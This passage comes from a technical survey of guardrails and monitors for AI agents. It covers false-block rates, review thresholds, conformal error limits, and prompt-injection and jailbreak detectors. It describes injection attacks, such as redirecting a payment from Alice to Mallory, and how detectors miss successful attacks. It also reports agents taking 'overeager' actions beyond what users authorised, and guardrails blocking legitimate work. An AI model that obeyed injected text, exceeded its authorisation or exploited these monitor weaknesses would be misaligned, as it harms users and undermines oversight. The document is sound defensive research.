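| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

If a guardrail falsely blocks 1% of legitimate calls, nearly one in five 20-call tasks would run into a false block. To bring that down to 1% of tasks, the operator needs a per-call rate of about 0.05%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 6,000 legitimate calls without a false block.

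Published false-positive rates use different units. *DreamGuard* counts a safe run as a false positive if the guardrail intervenes at any step. If errors are independent, a 10% false-positive rate for 20-step runs corresponds to about 0.5% per step.

Errors are rarely independent, however. Here are three ways in which a guardrail could block 1% of legitimate calls overall, if every task has 20 calls:

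| Where the errors fall | Tasks with a false block | False blocks per affected task |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly and independently | 18% | 1.1 |
| In a tenth of tasks, at 10% per call | 9% | 2.3 |
| In 1% of tasks, on every call | 1% | 20 |

When false blocks are correlated, they affect fewer tasks, but each affected task has more of them. Retrying also helps less. If errors are independent, a second attempt at the same call gets through 99% of the time, but if the guardrail blocked the call because of its type, it will probably block the retry too.

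There is some evidence that errors cluster this way. *StepGuard* (2026) classifies the 307 false positives of a guardrail that checks individual tool calls, and 43.6% of them were legitimate uses of sensitive tools. Someone who uses an agent to pay invoices would therefore see many more false blocks than average, and someone who uses it to search documents would see fewer.

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained a guardrail to check tool calls against a company's written policies. On the main test set of 1,070 episodes, which average 3.3 calls each, the guardrail wrongly flagged 5.3% of compliant calls. If errors on different calls were independent, it would have flagged about 16% of compliant episodes, but it flagged only 12.5%. The gap could arise because errors cluster in the same episodes or because compliant episodes had fewer calls than average.

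False blocks can disrupt a much larger share of longer runs. On VIOLA, a separate benchmark with about 15 calls per run, the same guardrail blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 compliant runs. If errors were independent, a false-block rate of 7% per call would be enough to produce that result. Eighteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a guardrail with this problem would be close to unusable for long tasks.

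### After the block

A block stops one call. The agent may then retry it, find another way to reach the same goal, do something else or give up. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied what agents did after being blocked by AttriGuard, a guardrail that checks whether an agent would still propose a call if outside text influenced it less.

They ran 14 tasks in three conditions: with no added text, with outside text that agreed with the user, and with outside text that told the agent to do something the user hadn't authorised. They ran each task five times per condition with the guardrail on and five times with it off, for a total of 420 runs. These are the results with the conflicting text:

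| Outcome | Guardrail off | Guardrail on | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action took effect | 17/70 | 2/70 | −21.4 (−42.9 to −4.3) |
| User's authorised outcome preserved | 38/70 | 47/70 | +12.9 (−11.4 to +38.6) |

The guardrail clearly reduced unauthorised outcomes. Its effect on the outcomes users wanted is uncertain, since the interval runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. With only 14 tasks, repeating each one five times doesn't narrow the interval much.

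The outcome after a block depended heavily on whether the block was correct. AttriGuard blocked the unauthorised action in 13 runs, and in 12 of them the agent went on to complete the authorised action. It blocked an authorised action in nine runs, all of which ended without the authorised outcome. This makes sense, because an agent can still make the right payment after a wrong one is blocked, but has no correct alternative if the right one is blocked. Nine runs from so few tasks can't establish how often agents recover from false blocks in general.

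Ahad and colleagues found that users lost more authorised outcomes to the guardrail when the outside text agreed with their request than when it conflicted, by 24 percentage points. They had predicted the opposite. Together with the table, this implies that when the outside text agreed with the user, the agent achieved the authorised outcome in eight fewer of the 70 runs with the guardrail on than with it off. Most users would be in a situation like this most of the time, with no attack for the guardrail to stop.

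Anthropic is more optimistic that agents can recover from false blocks. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail for the company's coding agent, in which a classifier replaces permission prompts to the user. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. Anthropic says a false block therefore leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds another way, but gives no figures for how often it does. The claim is plausible for programming, where several commands can often do the same job.

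After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, that rate would almost never produce three false blocks in a row, but correlated errors could easily do so if the agent kept trying similar commands.

A block can also affect which later calls the guardrail checks. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, some interventions caused the software to skip its normal check on the next set of calls. This affected 18 of the 168 sensitive calls made with the guardrail on, and two of the 18 carried out the unauthorised action. A small patch fixed this bug, but a test that ended at the first block would have missed it.

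### How many tasks still finish

Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that identifies outside text that influenced the agent and checks it against a set of rules. On 200 inputs, turning the monitor on reduced attack success from 16% to 0% and task completion from 60% to 28%. If both rates cover all 200 inputs, there were 32 fewer successful attacks and 64 fewer completed tasks.

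How the software responds to a flag may explain part of this loss. It cancels the pending call and deletes the earlier tool results, so the agent loses information it had already gathered. A gentler response to the same flags might have saved some of the tasks. The runs with and without the monitor were also separate, so chance variation in the agent's behaviour could explain some of the difference.

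In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of guardrails for agents that act in physical environments, task completion fell at nearly the same rate as false blocks rose. These guardrails screen for harmful instructions rather than prompt injections. Completion here means that the agent finished its task, unlike the figure of the same name in STARS.

| False-positive rate on safe tasks | Completion measured | Completion if every false positive ends the task |
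|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| 18.1% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| 26.8% | 45.2% | 45.3% |

The last column is the unguarded completion rate multiplied by the share of tasks without a false positive. The match suggests that these agents almost never recovered from a false block. In a system like this, the false-positive rate per task is a good guide to what users lose. That rate overstates the loss where agents can recover, as Anthropic says its coding agent can.

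Completion figures can also miss damage. In 13 of the 420 AttriGuard runs, the benchmark counted the task as a success even though the agent had lost the outcome the user authorised. Ahad and colleagues also had three models regenerate single decisions in recorded runs, then replayed the original steps that followed. In 23 of 78 cases, the regenerated action had a different immediate effect, but the task usually still passed. The model had called the right tool in 22 of those 23 cases, so checking the tool's name would not have revealed the change.

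### Holding calls for review

With a second threshold, a guardrail can escalate doubtful calls instead of blocking them. The best pair of thresholds follows from the earlier cost rule with one addition, the cost of a review, C_review. If the reviewer always decides correctly, holding a call is cheaper than either allowing or blocking it when

C_review / C_miss < p < 1 − C_review / C_block

This is a version of Chow's rule. In its simplest form, both errors have a loss of 1, and the classifier abstains whenever its confidence in the more likely answer is below 1 − C_review.

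Suppose again that a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false block, which put the blocking threshold at 0.01, and that a review is a tenth as bad as a false block. If reviewers make no mistakes, the operator should hold calls with risk scores between about 0.001 and 0.90 for review and block only those above 0.90. Review would eliminate most false blocks, but the range is so wide that it might include a large share of all legitimate calls.

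Most operators can't review that many calls. With a fixed budget, they should start with the calls for which a review saves the most. For each call, the saving is the cost of the better automatic decision minus the cost of the review:

min(p × C_miss, (1 − p) × C_block) − C_review

With these costs, the saving from review is largest at p = 0.01, the original blocking threshold. The operator should widen the review band from there until it uses up the budget, keeping the saving equal at both ends. For example, calls at 0.005 and 0.505 are equally worth reviewing. Reviewing the highest-scoring calls first would waste time on calls that the guardrail could safely block. That order is right only if the guardrail never blocks automatically.

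A developer can choose these two thresholds under either approach, by applying the formula to a calibrated score or by testing pairs of thresholds on labelled data and keeping the pair with the lowest total loss among those that fit the review budget.

A review budget that worked in testing can fail when traffic changes. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 calls a day, can review 50 of them, and sets the review band to hold 0.5% of calls. If a new document source raises that share to 2%, the guardrail holds 200 calls a day and 150 of them go unreviewed. The operator then has to let those calls run, refuse them or leave them waiting, and a call that waits indefinitely is effectively blocked for the user.

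False-block rates leave out unnecessary escalations, but *LatentRiskBench* includes them in its false-positive rate. Counted that way, the guardrail with two thresholds in the ten-call example at the start would have a rate of one in eight instead of zero. This prevents a developer from hiding interruptions by relabeling blocks as escalations, but it treats a two-second confirmation the same as a refused payment. Reporting blocks and escalations separately avoids both problems.

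Automated reviews also add time and expense. In the same benchmark, a language-model auditor that reconstructs the state of the workflow took a median of 430 milliseconds and cost about $0.0028 per action. A 20-call task would add roughly nine seconds and six cents, which is little compared with the cost of a person's time. Some checks are much slower. On safe tasks in the embodied-agent benchmark, a guardrail called RoboSafe had about 20 times the latency of the unguarded agent.

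### Moving the line between verifying and blocking

The guardrail in AgentPolicyForge assigns each call one of five levels: 0 (pass), 1 (monitor), 2 (verify), 3 (modify) or 4 (block). Shang and colleagues normally let only Level 4 stop a call, but they also recalculated the results as if every call at Level 2 or above had been blocked. The malicious instructions in these tests come from the user's own request and try to get the agent to break a policy, so they aren't indirect injections.

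| Guardrail | Levels that block | Attack success | Compliant episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 only | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Before training | 2 and above | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| After training | 4 only | 8.22% | 7.48% |
| After training | 2 and above | 2.99% | 12.52% |

These figures are for company scenarios similar to those in the training data, with 535 violating and 535 compliant episodes. Before training, the stricter rule stopped 88 more attacks and blocked 59 more compliant episodes. That looks like a good trade when half the episodes are attacks, but if only 1% were attacks, the same rates would mean about 66 more compliant episodes blocked for each extra attack stopped.

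If reviewers judged every Level 2 call correctly, the untrained guardrail would reduce attack success to 3.18% and still block 3.55% of compliant episodes. This is the most that escalation could achieve, and Shang and colleagues didn't test what happens when somebody verifies a call.

Training improved the guardrail at both settings of the rule when attacks and false blocks are considered together. Under the stricter rule, it reduced both attack success and false blocks. When only Level 4 was blocked, training cut attack success by more than half but doubled false blocks, partly because the guardrail labeled many calls "block" that it had previously labeled "verify".

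The choice of threshold can also affect which guardrail a developer selects. Shang and colleagues trained one version of their guardrail with new attack strategies added during training and a second with a fixed set. With blocking from Level 4, the version with added strategies had the lower attack success rate, 8.22% against 10.84%. With blocking from Level 2, the fixed-set version was very slightly ahead, at 2.80% against 2.99%. Of the 15 attacks that only the added-strategies version blocked at Level 4, the fixed-set version had already marked 13 as needing verification. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from a shift in the boundary between verifying and blocking.

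Like POLAR's score, this guardrail's output takes only a few values. In practice, it used only Levels 0, 2 and 4, so moving the threshold couldn't give the untrained version a false-block rate between 3.55% and 14.58%. Shang and colleagues also point out that the levels aren't calibrated probabilities.

### How carefully people review

Escalation helps only if reviewers catch the attacks sent to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they seem to examine some requests more closely than others.

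Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The problem may be smaller in practice than in the test. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly. Anthropic was also comparing human review with its own product. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher before an operator could rely on human review.

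Imperfect review changes the best thresholds considerably. If reviewers approve every legitimate call but catch only a share d of attacks, holding a call costs

C_review + p × (1 − d) × C_miss

With the costs used above and perfect reviewers, it was best to hold calls scored between 0.001 and 0.90 for review. If reviewers catch 13.6% of attacks, that band shrinks to between about 0.007 and 0.010. If they catch 5%, it disappears, and the operator would do better to allow or block every call automatically. A 13.6% catch rate would also remove most of the benefit of verification in AgentPolicyForge. Reviewers would stop about 12 of the extra 88 attacks, reducing attack success from 19.6% to 17.4% instead of to 3.2%.

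Reviewers can pay attention and still lack the information they need to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Reviewers would need to see the script, or at least what it will change.

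Too many requests can also lead users to switch the reviews off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users knew the risk but preferred it to answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports are a selection of problem cases, so they don't give the overall rate, but Anthropic's usage data shows that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. In those sessions, unnecessary requests have increased the number of missed attacks.

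Users who approve actions automatically may still supervise the agent in other ways. According to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

### A second model as the reviewer

Auto mode avoids most of the burden on people by sending flagged calls to a slower automated check. A fast classifier, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first checks each call that simple rules haven't already allowed. If it flags a call, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning step by step before deciding.

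| Classifier | Legitimate calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If errors were independent, the first stage alone would interrupt 83% of 20-call tasks, and both stages together would interrupt 8%. Adding the second stage also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The overeager actions in the test are real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised, but there are only 52 of them, so the figures for them are rough. The data theft attempts are synthetic.

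The results may be much worse on harder cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test by HKUST and ETH Zurich researchers that used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 safe actions and missed 115 of 142 unsafe ones. This is a second-hand account, and a language model did much of the labelling. But ambiguous requests are the ones an operator would want to send for review, so a low false-block rate on everyday traffic is weak evidence of how well a second model will handle them.

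A reviewer's value also depends on how often the agent would follow injected instructions without one. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Against three recent Claude models, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks off and no other safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. If an agent already resists nearly every injection, a guardrail has very few hijacked calls to catch, and almost all of its injection blocks will be false. However, the attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, so attackers who target the newer ones directly would probably succeed more often.

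## When no threshold separates legitimate from malicious actions

Retries and reviews can reduce the harm from a false block, but the number of false blocks depends first on how much the scores of legitimate and malicious calls overlap. In the ten-call example at the start, a legitimate call scores 0.70 and a malicious one scores 0.60, so every threshold misclassifies at least one of them. Moving the threshold trades false blocks for missed attacks along the score's ROC curve without changing the curve.

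Either approach lets you choose between candidate scores, and so between their curves. But neither can separate legitimate calls from malicious ones if the evidence behind every candidate score looks the same for both.

### The transfer to Alice

Ahad and colleagues built an experiment around this problem. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, and the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's result has to influence the transfer, but the user chose the recipient. If injected text gets the agent to pay Mallory instead, outside text also influences the transfer, but without the user's authority.

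Some guardrails treat this kind of influence as the sign of an attack. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, describe one that compares how strongly the user's request and each piece of outside text support a proposed action. To measure the support from one source, it removes that source and calculates how much less likely a language model becomes to produce the same action:

support = [log P(action | full context) − log P(action | context without the source)] / length of the action

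The margin is the support from the user's request minus the support from the outside text. The guardrail flags the text if the margin is below a threshold, normally 0. A lower margin is more suspicious, so raising the threshold makes the guardrail flag more text.

A model can hardly produce Alice's account number without the source it came from. Most of the support for the payment therefore comes from the request if the user typed the number, but much of it moves to the tool's result if the banking tool supplied it. The margin then falls, although the payment is the same.

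Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases of this kind, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. In each case they kept the user's permission, the action and its intended effect fixed, and changed only whether one necessary value came from the user or from a legitimate tool. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B, scored these cases and an unauthorised version of each action, such as the payment to Mallory.

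| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in margin when the value comes from a tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average change in margin when the action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases made more attack-like by the change of source | 24/24 | 24/24 |
| Cases made more attack-like by the unauthorised action | 17/24 | 23/24 |
| Cases in which the change of source moved the margin farther | 23/24 | 14/24 |

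The harmless change made every case look more like an attack under both scorers. On average, it moved the margin about twice as far as making the action unauthorised did, though under Gemma this was true of only 14 cases. Unauthorised actions scored as more suspicious on average, so the margin does contain information about attacks. But a low margin could mean either that the action is unauthorised or that the agent looked something up.

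### Every possible threshold

Ahad and colleagues then tried every threshold at which any decision changes. The harmless cases are four versions of each of the 24. The last two columns compare matched sets of 48 actions.

| Scorer and threshold | Harmless cases flagged | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no harmless flags | 0/96 | 0/48 | 12/48 |
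| Llama, threshold of 0 | 41/96 | 30/48 | 36/48 |
| Gemma, no harmless flags | 0/96 | 0/48 | 18/48 |
| Gemma, best balanced accuracy | 7/96 | 0/48 | 19/48 |
| Gemma, threshold of 0 | 53/96 | 35/48 | 44/48 |

To avoid flagging any harmless case, an operator would have to miss 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama, or 62.5% with Gemma. At a threshold of 0, the Llama scorer catches 75% of the unauthorised actions but also flags 62.5% of the matched authorised ones. Flagging 62.5% of all actions at random would catch about 62.5% of the unauthorised actions, only 12.5 percentage points fewer.

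Intermediate thresholds don't solve the problem. At every threshold where the guardrail flags between 20% and 80% of harmless cases, changing the source of one value reverses the decision in at least 14 of the 24 cases with Llama and at least 15 with Gemma.

The trade-off looks worse at a realistic base rate. If 1% of calls are unauthorised and these rates hold, moving from the threshold with no false flags to a threshold of 0 would produce about 85 more false flags for each extra unauthorised action caught with Llama, and about 100 with Gemma. The zero false-flag rates are also optimistic, because Ahad and colleagues chose those thresholds using the same cases on which they measured the rates. With only 24 independent cases, the true false-flag rate could be as high as about 12%.

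These cases don't represent ordinary traffic, because Ahad and colleagues chose them so that the source of a value could change. Some evidence suggests that the pattern also occurs in ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's request was the stronger influence in 75% of actions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% when the agent had to find it. The comparison covers 25 tasks, and the interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points.

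Ahad and colleagues also had no access to CausalArmor's code, so they reconstructed its margin from the published description. Kim and colleagues report much better results for the complete system. In a simulated retail service with an adaptive attacker, the system reduced attack success from 89% to 4%, while task completion without attacks fell from 74% to 71%.

Both sets of results could be right, because CausalArmor doesn't block a flagged action. It removes suspected instructions from the outside text, tries to keep the facts, and has the agent propose an action again. A false flag on Alice's account number may therefore only delay the agent. In a separate check on 26 harmless decisions, the reconstructed system intervened in 18, and cleaning the text took an average of 2.4 seconds. The same margin would do far more damage in a guardrail that blocked everything it flagged.

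### Two guardrails with other checks

Ahad and colleagues ran the same cases through AgentWatcher and AttriGuard, which don't depend on a single threshold.

| Guardrail | Authorised actions flagged or blocked | Unauthorised actions flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWatcher, outside text agrees with the user | 4/24 | 21/24 |
| AgentWatcher, outside text conflicts with the user | 24/24 | 24/24 |
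| AttriGuard | 113/240 (47.1%) | 87/240 (36.3%) |

The written rules in *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) exempt instructions needed for the user's task. The monitor separated legitimate from malicious actions fairly well when the outside text agreed with the user, but not at all when the text conflicted with the user.

The failure follows partly from AgentWatcher's task, which Wang and colleagues define as deciding whether the outside text contains malicious instructions. In the conflicting cases the text did contain them, so a flag was correct by that definition, but it was still a false block for the user when the agent was about to make the payment the user wanted.

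AttriGuard (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes weakened versions of the outside text, trying to remove anything that works as an instruction, and reruns the agent with them. If the agent proposes exactly the same call again, the call passes automatically. Otherwise, a more tolerant review decides whether the two calls are close enough. The researchers report that no fixed attack succeeded in their tests and that task completion fell by about 3%.

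On the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked authorised actions 10.8 percentage points more often than unauthorised ones. The 95% interval runs from 36.3 points more often to 14.6 points less often, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 240 runs for each type of action come from only 24 cases.

The review blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls it received (86 of 101) than of the authorised ones (112 of 169). But 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls had already passed automatically, compared with 70 of the authorised ones. Tuning only the review's strictness could therefore have stopped at most 102 of the 240 unauthorised calls (43%), and a review strict enough to block everything would also have stopped up to 170 of the authorised ones (71%).

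### Attempted attacks and successful ones

Because AgentWatcher flags conflicting text, its malicious recall also depends on what recall is meant to cover. Stopping the correct payment to Alice counts as a catch if recall covers every attempted injection, but as a false block if it covers only unauthorised actions.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, show how far recall of attempted attacks can differ from recall of successful ones. They studied jailbreaks, using a harmfulness score computed from a model's internal attention patterns. The score separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones well, with an ROC area of 0.936. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful requests in a form meant to get past its safeguards, and 27 succeeded. They set the blocking thresholds using harmless prompts:

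| False-positive rate | Failed attempts blocked | Successful attempts blocked | All attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 31/73 (42.5%) | 4/27 (14.8%) | 35/100 |
| 11.1% | 59/73 (80.8%) | 8/27 (29.6%) | 67/100 |

At both thresholds, the filter mainly removed requests that the model would have refused anyway. Loosening the limit on false positives raised recall of all attempts from 35% to 67%, but stopped only four more successful ones. A successful attempt scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time, so no threshold could have caught successful attempts at a higher rate than failed ones.

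At the first threshold, the filter still blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attempts as random blocking would have at the same rate of refused harmless requests. Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's internal patterns, using labels for whether each attempt succeeded. It separated successes from failures better than the filter did, with an ROC area of 0.93. A developer whose test labels record only harmful intent would have no reason to look for that classifier's score, whether they chose the blocking threshold or the risk score first.

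These results are based on 27 successes and on automated judges. A second judge counted only 14 successes, though the harmfulness score ranked them just as badly. The effect also depends on the model under attack. When Mistral generated the answers, most results were too close to chance to show a reversal.

Evidence is mixed on whether prompt-injection detectors are worse at detecting attacks that succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares signals inside language models. On a Qwen model, PIShield, a detector trained to recognise the presence of an injection, had an ROC area of 0.898 for unsuccessful attacks but 0.637 for successful ones. Three other signals in the paper ranked successful attacks more strongly. In *Confidently Wrong*, the two production detectors did not show this pattern. The injections they missed succeeded 39–44% of the time, and those they caught would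 have succeeded 37–46% of the time.

Recall of successful attacks is closer to the harm an operator wants to prevent, but it depends on both the agent and the guardrail, so a developer has to measure it again after changing the agent's model. Recall of attempts is more stable, and detecting attempts can reveal an attack even when the agent resists it. A developer who reports both measures can tell whether a lower threshold prevents harm or only blocks attacks that would have failed.

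### Better evidence about authority

Giving a detector new evidence can reduce missed attacks and false blocks at the same time, which changing the threshold cannot do. The detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reads the user's question alongside the retrieved text, while the ProtectAI classifier reads only the text. The detector caught 10.6 percentage points more attacks than ProtectAI's 88.8%, and its false-positive rate was less than half of ProtectAI's 7.0%. The detector's own developers ran the test, and the two systems differ in more than the extra input, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's warning that classifiers often lack the necessary context.

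For the transfer to Alice, the missing context is which decisions the user authorised each source to make. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) defines outside text as an indirect injection if it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, however ordinary the wording. The paper suggests accepting each important detail of a tool call only from a source authorised to set it.

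*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) implements a similar idea. A language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools, permitted effects and permitted sources for each detail, and a fixed set of rules checks every proposed call against the list. For the transfer, the list could require the recipient to come from the user and the account number to come from the bank's record for that recipient. The payment to Alice would pass whether or not the agent had looked up her account number, while a payment to Mallory would fail.

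Li and colleagues report the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 15 combinations of benchmark and model. In the runs they timed, their checks made the agent take 1.63 times as long, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, an earlier system that plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside text.

This approach shifts much of the difficulty to writing the permissions. *APEX* (2026) argues that someone has to state what is authorised, because a guardrail can't infer it from what the agent does. Users rarely list every step, so a model has to fill the gaps, and leaving out a permission the agent needs causes a false block.

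*TACT-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence of this by comparing the calls that two guardrails blocked in 1,242 harmless episodes with the calls each task authorised. All 32 calls that Tool-Guard blocked were unauthorised, so they were not false blocks, even though the episodes were harmless. Policy-Guard, which holds calls until the agent completes steps such as getting the user's confirmation, stopped 322 authorised calls. Of these, 175 passed later and 147 never did. The 147 occurred in 101 episodes, 100 of which failed.

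More reasoning about doubtful calls can recover some of this loss. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a guardrail that flags calls outside the plan or scope of the user's task, then sends them to a reasoning model. The reasoning model cleared 23 of 73 flagged harmless calls and wrongly cleared only one of 238 malicious ones. This reduced the share of harmless calls flagged from 26.5% to about 18%, which is still far too high for automatic blocking.

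Some attacks would also pass a perfect check of sources. Wang and colleagues give the example of an injection that leaves an email's recipient unchanged but adds a phishing advertisement to the body. A rule about who may receive the email wouldn't catch it. The user may also let a source decide what the agent does, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list in a shared file. AttriGuard isn't meant to stop attacks in this case, according to He and colleagues, because anyone who can edit the file can add a task, and the agent would be following the source the user named.

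## Setting the threshold from an error limit

When the scores of legitimate and malicious calls overlap, an operator must accept some errors but can still limit one kind. The developer first builds the best available risk score, as in continuous-risk-first selection. The operator then sets a limit, such as false blocks on at most 1% of legitimate calls, and derives the threshold from it. In this second step, the operator evaluates decisions, as in threshold-first selection, with the same aim as the Neyman-Pearson objective. The step adds a statistical guarantee that, under certain assumptions, the limit will hold on new calls.

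*Passing the Test You Trained On* picks its 1% threshold on the same harmless text it uses for evaluation and acknowledges that an operator would have to choose it in advance.

### A limit on false blocks

The split-conformal rule sets a threshold from legitimate calls alone. The developer freezes the score, applies it to n legitimate calls that played no part in building it, and sorts the results from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

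k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the limit and the brackets mean rounding up. The guardrail blocks only calls that score above this threshold.

With 199 calls and a 1% limit, k is 200 × 0.99 = 198, so the threshold is the 198th score. A new legitimate call from the same traffic is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The guardrail blocks it only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/200, or 1%.

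The conformal rule is slightly stricter than counting false blocks in the sample. With 1,000 legitimate scores, setting the threshold so that ten of them (1%) fall above it gives an average false-block rate of 11/1,001, or 1.1%, on new calls, so the rule allows only nine. The difference matters more in small samples. *PVDetector* (2026), which describes an injection detector for agents with a specific purpose, sets a 1% limit using 100 harmless queries. If one of the 100 scores above the threshold, the average rate on new queries could be as high as 2%.

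With a 1% limit and fewer than 99 examples, k is larger than n, so no finite threshold meets the limit and the guardrail could never block anything. A 0.1% limit needs at least 999 examples. A 0.05% limit, which would keep false blocks to about 1% of 20-call tasks, needs at least 1,999.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that methods of this kind work regardless of the quality of the underlying model. If a score contained no information about attacks, the rule would still limit false blocks to 1%, but the guardrail would catch only about 1% of attacks.

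### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration calls and the new call is equally likely. Independent samples of the same traffic meet this condition. If the 199 calls come from ten long tasks, a call from an eleventh task may not resemble them, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but an operator has only one set. With 199 calls and continuous scores, about 41% of possible sets give a threshold with a true false-block rate above 1%, and about 9% give one above 2%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that the average guarantee can fail for a large fraction of users, those with "unlucky" calibration data, and develops a stricter version that holds with high probability for the set in use.

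The stricter version needs more data. To be 90% confident that the true rate of false blocks is at most 1%, an operator needs at least 230 legitimate calls, and with only 230, the threshold has to be the highest score among them. With 1,000 calls, the stricter version allows five to score above the threshold, while the looser version allows nine.

An overall limit on false blocks can also hide a high rate for one kind of call. If payments make up 2% of legitimate calls, a guardrail could block half of them and still meet a 1% limit overall. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes a similar problem with limits on whole tool calls, which can hide failures in rare but dangerous fields such as the recipient or account number. It proposes a separate threshold and limit for each type of field. An operator could likewise set a separate threshold and false-block limit for payments, but would need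 at least 99 legitimate payments for a 1% limit.

### What the limit costs in recall

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested the rule on phishing and spam emails. They set one threshold in the ordinary way, aiming for 1% false positives on validation data, and another by the conformal rule with 2,000 legitimate emails. They then applied both to new emails from the same sources:

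| Scoring model | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | False positives, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the limit for all three models. It barely reduced recall for BERT but cut it by a third for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so the next threshold that met the limit was much stricter than necessary. When Bista and colleagues averaged its scores over three runs with some randomness, they got 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives.

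The comparison probably overstates the value of the conformal rule. Sampling error can't explain Claude's 4.0%, because the ordinary threshold was set on 1,705 legitimate emails, and at a 1% rate the error for a sample that size is only about a quarter of a percentage point. With 11 possible scores, many legitimate emails may have scored exactly at the threshold, and the system may have flagged all of them. If so, an ordinary threshold that handled ties properly would have come much closer to the limit.

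Bista and colleagues also use the rule to set several levels of response. They set one threshold so that at most 10% of legitimate emails go to a human analyst or a stricter response, and another so that at most 0.5% are blocked automatically. An operator can therefore choose separate limits for escalations and blocks and set both thresholds on the same score.

### One limit for a whole task

An error limit on each call doesn't directly limit how many tasks run into a false block, because errors accumulate over a task. *DreamGuard* instead applies the split-conformal rule to the highest score from each safe run. The guardrail never interrupts a run whose highest score is below the threshold, so the limit covers the whole run, however the errors on individual calls are related.

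The blocking threshold applies to a score for the immediate danger of an action, while the holding threshold applies to a score that combines that danger with risk built up over the run. The share of safe runs held or blocked is at most the sum of the two error limits, so with limits of 5% for holds and 1% for blocks, at most 6% of safe runs would be interrupted.

Each data point is now a run rather than a call, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 safe runs. If there are too few, DreamGuard uses the highest score it has as the threshold. With 50 runs, that would give an average false-alarm rate of about 2%, even if the operator had set a lower limit. The runs also have to be about as long as those in live use, because a longer run has more chances to reach a high score.

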